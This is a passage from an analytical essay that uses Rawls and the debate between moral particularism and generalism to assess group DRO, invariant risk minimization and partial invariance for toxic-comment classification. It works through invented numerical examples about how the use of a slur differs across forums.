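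The comparison with Rawls is loose. His principle ranks the basic institutions of a society by the life prospects they offer the worst-off, measured in goods such as income and opportunities, and it applies only once equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity are secure. Group DRO ranks classifiers by their loss on the group where it is highest. That group might be a forum of surgeons whose black humour is often misclassified, even though surgeons are not among the worst-off in society. Loss also combines harms to different people, since a false positive silences an author and a false negative exposes readers to abuse. Rawls was also concerned with institutions that people cannot easily leave, whereas the users Hashimoto and colleagues consider can leave when they are dissatisfied. Nor does Rawls's work clearly favour group DRO over its rivals, because Heidari and colleagues derive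 equalized odds from his account of equality of opportunity.

His *veil of ignorance*, the thought experiment of choosing rules without knowing who one will be, is no more decisive. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Maximin picks the first because its lowest benefit is higher, although the second gives four of the five people more and raises the total from 4 to 5. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would probably pick the second. The paper scores a model by the sum of $b^\alpha$ over people's benefits $b$, where a lower $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the first model scores 4.47 and the second 4.98. Maximin is the limit of extreme risk aversion, while a risk-neutral person would choose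 the lowest average loss, which is ERM. Rawls resisted this reasoning because he thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning equal chances.

Group DRO can be justified without Rawls. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for using objectives of this kind: uncertainty about how large each group will be, and the belief that it is right to help a group in need. Only the second reason still applies if the company knows that its mix of comments will stay the same.

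That second reason applies to groups in need, but a high loss is an unreliable sign of need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone (2023) call a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and someone could improve it for them without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged ones. On this view, the company should ask whether better data or a better model could lower the 16.8%, and what loss of accuracy on other comments would be reasonable. Making the second group's results worse would not count as progress, and neither would extra effort for the surgeons. But no training loss specifies which groups are disadvantaged or how much accuracy others should give up for them, so the company would have to decide both.

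## Whether moral relevance is stable across contexts

In the comment moderator example, IRM dropped mockery because it counted for more on one forum than on another. The method suits moral labels only if the considerations that affect a verdict do so in much the same way everywhere. *Moral particularists* doubt this. They think a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and that good moral judgement does not consist in applying principles. *Generalists* think moral judgement depends on principles, even when people cannot state them.

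### Reasons that change with the case

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy bases particularism on what he calls the *holism of reasons*. A reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. An act's illegality is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life.

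The drug example shows how holism causes trouble for IRM. Suppose half the objects are red, and the people who took the drug form one environment and everyone else another. Objects that look red are always red in one environment and never red in the other, so IRM discards red appearance as a predictor. Yet anyone who knew who had taken the drug could name every object's colour correctly from how it looked to them.

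McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can fully codify a mature moral outlook. However carefully someone wrote the rules, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong." The person need not have changed their mind, because no formula had captured their view.

In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains the act, but other concerns might also have applied. McDowell thinks a virtuous person is distinguished by the ability to see which fact matters most in the situation, and that no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could replace this ability. He adds that some considerations are *silenced* rather than outweighed. A courageous person may care about staying alive and still not see the danger in a particular situation as any reason to run.

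McDowell argues that judgement without a formula need not be arbitrary. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a person told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing they wrote earlier ruled this out, just as an underspecified model's training data do not rule out strange behaviour on new cases. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, continuing a series in the same way depends on a shared sense of what counts as similar. If so, moral judgement can also be consistent without a formula.

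### A slur on two forums

Suppose a slur is toxic in 90% of uses by outsiders and 10% of uses by members of the group it names. The table gives invented figures for two forums.

| Kind of comment | Toxic | Share of forum 1 | Share of forum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used by an outsider | 90% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Slur used by a member | 10% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| No slur | 10% | 97.0% | 92.0% |

Outsiders account for 80% of the slur's uses on forum 1 and 30% on forum 2. The share of uses that are toxic is therefore $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ on forum 1 and $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 34\%$ on forum 2.

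If the model's only input is whether a comment contains the slur, IRM discards the word, because comments containing it are toxic 74% of the time on one forum and 34% on the other. It then predicts 11.9%, the overall toxic rate on both forums, for every comment. If the input also includes who is speaking, every rate in the table is the same on both forums, and IRM predicts 90% when an outsider uses the slur and 10% for everything else.

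This illustrates the generalist reply to holism. The word's significance seemed to change between forums only because the description left out the speaker, and it is stable once the speaker is included. The example satisfies holism, since the same word counts towards removal from one speaker and not from another, yet a two-line rule covers it. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally that reasons may depend on context in ways that principles can describe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains. On their reading, even Kant accepted something like holism, because he thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

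In *Particularism and the Real World*, Hooker (2008) questions the distinction between a reason and the conditions that allow it to count, which holism relies on. He considers it unnecessary and argues that it would not lead to particularism anyway. On a view he has defended elsewhere, the slur and the speaker's identity would both be parts of one larger reason, which always counts the same way.

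In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example of how moral verdicts change with the description of an act. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that there must be a pattern behind such verdicts, because people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases.

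### Whether any description is complete

The particularist can answer that the description is still incomplete when it includes the speaker. Suppose nine in ten of the members' uses are friendly and 2% of those are toxic, while the rest are hostile and 82% of those are toxic. Overall, 10% of the members' uses are toxic, as in the table. On a third forum, where half of the members' uses are hostile, 42% are toxic, but the rule based on word and speaker still predicts 10%. The company could add the speaker's tone to the description, but it would still omit whether someone is quoting the slur to report abuse.

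Dancy describes the same process with promises. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force, and the list of qualifications has no obvious end. The philosopher Richard Holton's version of particularism fits the example closely. He allows that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all.

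To see what this means for IRM, let $d$ be the description the model uses and $u$ the relevant facts it leaves out. If the forum makes no further difference once both are known, the toxic rate on forum $e$ is

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid d, e) = \sum_u P(\text{toxic} \mid d, u)\, P(u \mid d, e)$$

This rate is stable if the omitted facts make no difference, or if they are equally common on every forum. Generalists expect some finite $d$ to meet the first condition, and particularists deny that any does. But IRM compares averages, so it can also succeed under the second condition, no matter how many exceptions there are. Particularism is a problem for IRM only where exceptions are more common in some environments than in others, as when communities use a word differently.

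If the particularist is right and the forums are varied enough, every feature will have a different relation to toxicity somewhere. Then the only predictor that can satisfy IRM's condition is one that gives every comment the same score. In the example, this score is 11.9%, even for a slur from an outsider, which is toxic 90% of the time. A moderator that removed comments scoring above 50% would remove nothing. If the overall toxic rate also differs between forums, not even this predictor satisfies the condition.

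A description can also be too fine. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of comment, so the roughly two million comments in Civil Comments would average about two of each kind. If every comment has its own description, no two environments share one, and IRM's condition places no constraint on the predictor. Philosophers similarly worry that Hooker's larger reasons, which include all the relevant circumstances, may rarely occur twice.

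Most participants in the debate agree that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. This guarantees some true generalizations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that these do not count as moral principles, partly because they include so much irrelevant detail. They resemble a table that lists every possible comment with its verdict. The generalist needs descriptions that are detailed enough for their moral relevance to stay the same across contexts, but short enough to apply to more than one case.

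McKeever and Ridge argue that because wise people judge new cases reliably, only a finite number of considerations can matter, and a finite number of conditions must affect them in regular ways. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, finds this unconvincing and offers an account of how someone can know that a particular act is right without relying on principles. One possible reply to McKeever and Ridge is that moral wisdom may apply to a wide range of cases and still fail in a completely new situation.

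The argument from learning is also disputed. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in ways only a generalist can accept. McDowell answers that a formula would make learning harder to explain. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some discussion of them and can then judge new ones. If judging required a formula, the pupil would have to guess it from the same few examples.

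People's ability to learn from examples suggests that a learner with limited experience can pick up whatever moral cases have in common. It does not show that anyone could express this as a list of features such as word and speaker. IRM does not need such a list, but it does need a representation with a stable relation to the label, and human learning is not strong evidence that one exists.

Dancy has another objection to complicated principles, which matters less for prediction. He argues that a complete set of qualifications would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in the case, but would not itself be the reason. For example, the fact that nobody forced you to promise is not a reason to keep the promise, but it allows the promise to be one. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists think that even where the principle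 that killing is wrong except in self-defence gives the right verdict, the features of the case make the act right or wrong, not the principle. A classifier needs only the guarantee, but the distinction would matter if the company had to tell someone why it removed their comment.

### Partial invariance

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, propose a weaker stability requirement. They group similar environments into clusters and run IRM separately within each one, which produces a different model for each cluster. A feature's relationship to the label then has to be stable only within a cluster.

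They motivate the idea by changing the example with one cause and one effect from the original IRM paper:

$$Y = X_1 + P X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise}$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ both cause $Y$, but the strength $P$ of $X_2$'s effect differs between environments. $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$, and its usefulness for predicting $Y$ changes with the variance of the other variables. IRM keeps only $X_1$. It drops $X_2$ and $X_3$ because their relationships with $Y$ vary, although only $X_3$ is misleading and $X_2$, like mockery, is relevant.

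Suppose that $P$ is 1, 2 or 3, and that $X_2$ and the noise in $Y$ each have a variance of 10. IRM's rule, which predicts that $Y$ equals $X_1$, has a mean squared error of $10 + 10P^2$, which is 20, 50 and 100 for the three values of $P$. If someone first clusters the environments by $P$, IRM can keep $X_2$ within each cluster and still drop $X_3$, as long as the variances differ across the environments in that cluster. The error then falls to 10 in every environment.

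Choraria and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 24 environments. In each, a model has to separate two classes using a single number. Both classes shift upwards by a fixed amount from one environment to the next. With a shift of 0.1, the best cut-off moves from 1.5 in the first environment to 3.8 in the last, so no single cut-off is best everywhere. They compared one model for all 24 environments with separate models for 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 clusters of environments, and with an ordinary model for each environment.

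When neighbouring environments overlapped heavily, the single IRM model had fairly equal risks across environments but a high average risk. Using more clusters lowered the average and made the risks less equal. With little overlap, clustering usually helped only slightly, but it improved both measures when the two classes were also easy to tell apart. These results come from one-dimensional artificial data, and the models were tested on the same environments they were trained for. They show how the trade-off can work, but not whether clustering would help on real comments or new forums.

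Choraria and colleagues mention online forums as a possible application, because a discussion that would be toxic when directed at another group may not be toxic within the group itself. Suppose clustering separates forums like the first in the slur example from forums like the second, but the model still doesn't know who is speaking. In the first cluster it would remove every comment with the slur, 26% of them wrongly, including members' civil uses. In the second it would leave them all up, 34% of them wrongly. A model that knew the speaker would be wrong about 10%. Clustering lets the word's significance depend on the forum, but in this example it depends on the speaker.

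Partial invariance leaves open how to choose the clusters of environments and how to decide which cluster a new case belongs to. A company that put two forums in one cluster would be assuming that the same things matter on both. Very broad clusters reduce the method to ordinary IRM, while clusters of one forum each leave nothing to compare. The method therefore allows moral relevance to depend on context, but someone must specify in advance how far each context extends.

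### Judgement learned from cases and rules fixed in advance

McDowell's pupil learns from examples and a little discussion, without a formula. A model trained with ERM appears to learn in much the same way, since it receives comments and verdicts but no principle. IRM also divides the data into environments and excludes any feature whose bearing on the verdict differs between them. Nobody has to write down which features do matter, but the exclusion is still a rule, because someone fixes it before training and the method applies it to every feature, regardless of the particular case.

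Particularists have a specific reason to object to this rule. Dancy warns against inferring that a feature must matter in one case because it mattered in another, and IRM in effect treats a feature as possibly irrelevant in one case because it mattered differently in others. On a holist view, genuine reasons normally vary in this way, so the variation is not evidence of irrelevance. McDowell's courageous person disregards danger in a particular situation that calls for doing so, whereas IRM makes a model disregard a feature everywhere because of how it behaved in the data as a whole.

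The exclusion of unstable features can be more or less strict. Dancy distinguishes *absolute* principles, which settle the verdict alone, from *contributory* ones, which other considerations can outweigh. The full IRM condition resembles an absolute principle, since it rules out an unstable feature however well the feature predicts. IRMv1's penalty is closer to a contributory one, since a feature that predicts well enough can outweigh it. A developer who sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, therefore also decides how easily predictive value can override the exclusion.

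One can also defend a fixed exclusion as a protection against bias. Generalists argue that principles adopted in advance help people resist *special pleading*, or unknowingly making exceptions in their own favour. Dancy's remedy is to look again as hard as one can at the reasons in the case. But annotators on a hostile forum who penalize any mention of a minority may believe they are judging each comment on its merits, and looking again may not change their minds. A rule that discounts features penalized on only some forums could correct for this without their cooperation.

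Hooker's argument from predictability also supports fixed rules. People cooperate more easily when they can predict what others will do, and he thinks shared rules help them do this. Dancy replies that people who judge case by case can be predictable too. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed closely when they had detailed guidelines, which favours Hooker but doesn't show that the annotators were right. However, the argument only supports rules that users can read. Knowing that a company divided its training data by forum would not help users predict which comments it will remove.

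The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* raises the possibility that particularism is true for an ideal judge while ordinary people do better with a simpler public code. Dancy answers that morality is not an institution set up for a purpose. Even if that answer works for morality, it doesn't apply to comment moderation, which is such an institution, so a company can accept particularism about ethics and still choose to moderate by rules.

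ERM has no explicit rule for excluding information, but the model cannot use whatever the data collectors left out. If the dataset does not record who wrote each comment, the model cannot distinguish members from outsiders. If the annotators did not know who wrote the comments either, they may have labelled many friendly uses of the slur as toxic, and adding the speaker later would not recover the distinction. The way the company samples comments can also change which ones are removed. Suppose the word is the model's only input. If the company collects equal numbers of comments from the two forums, the slur has a pooled toxic rate of 45%, so a moderator using a 50% cut-off leaves it up. If the company instead collects equal numbers of comments containing the slur from each forum, the rate is 54% and the moderator removes every use.

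Empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses any recorded feature that improves its predictions, so it mostly leaves out features that nobody recorded. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also discards some features that are recorded and predictive. Its exclusions are therefore easier to identify and dispute, provided the company says how it divided the data and checks what the model dropped. ERM's exclusions may go unnoticed because nobody chose them as a moral rule.

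In both cases, people limit which features the model can use, and the model learns from examples how strongly the remaining ones should count. McDowell's argument also applies to the trained classifier, which is a finite formula that a computer applies mechanically, even if nobody can read it. If McDowell is right, the classifier will eventually misjudge some comments, whichever objective produced it. An appeal to a person could help with those comments, but only if that person can consider facts the model never received, such as who used the slur and to whom.
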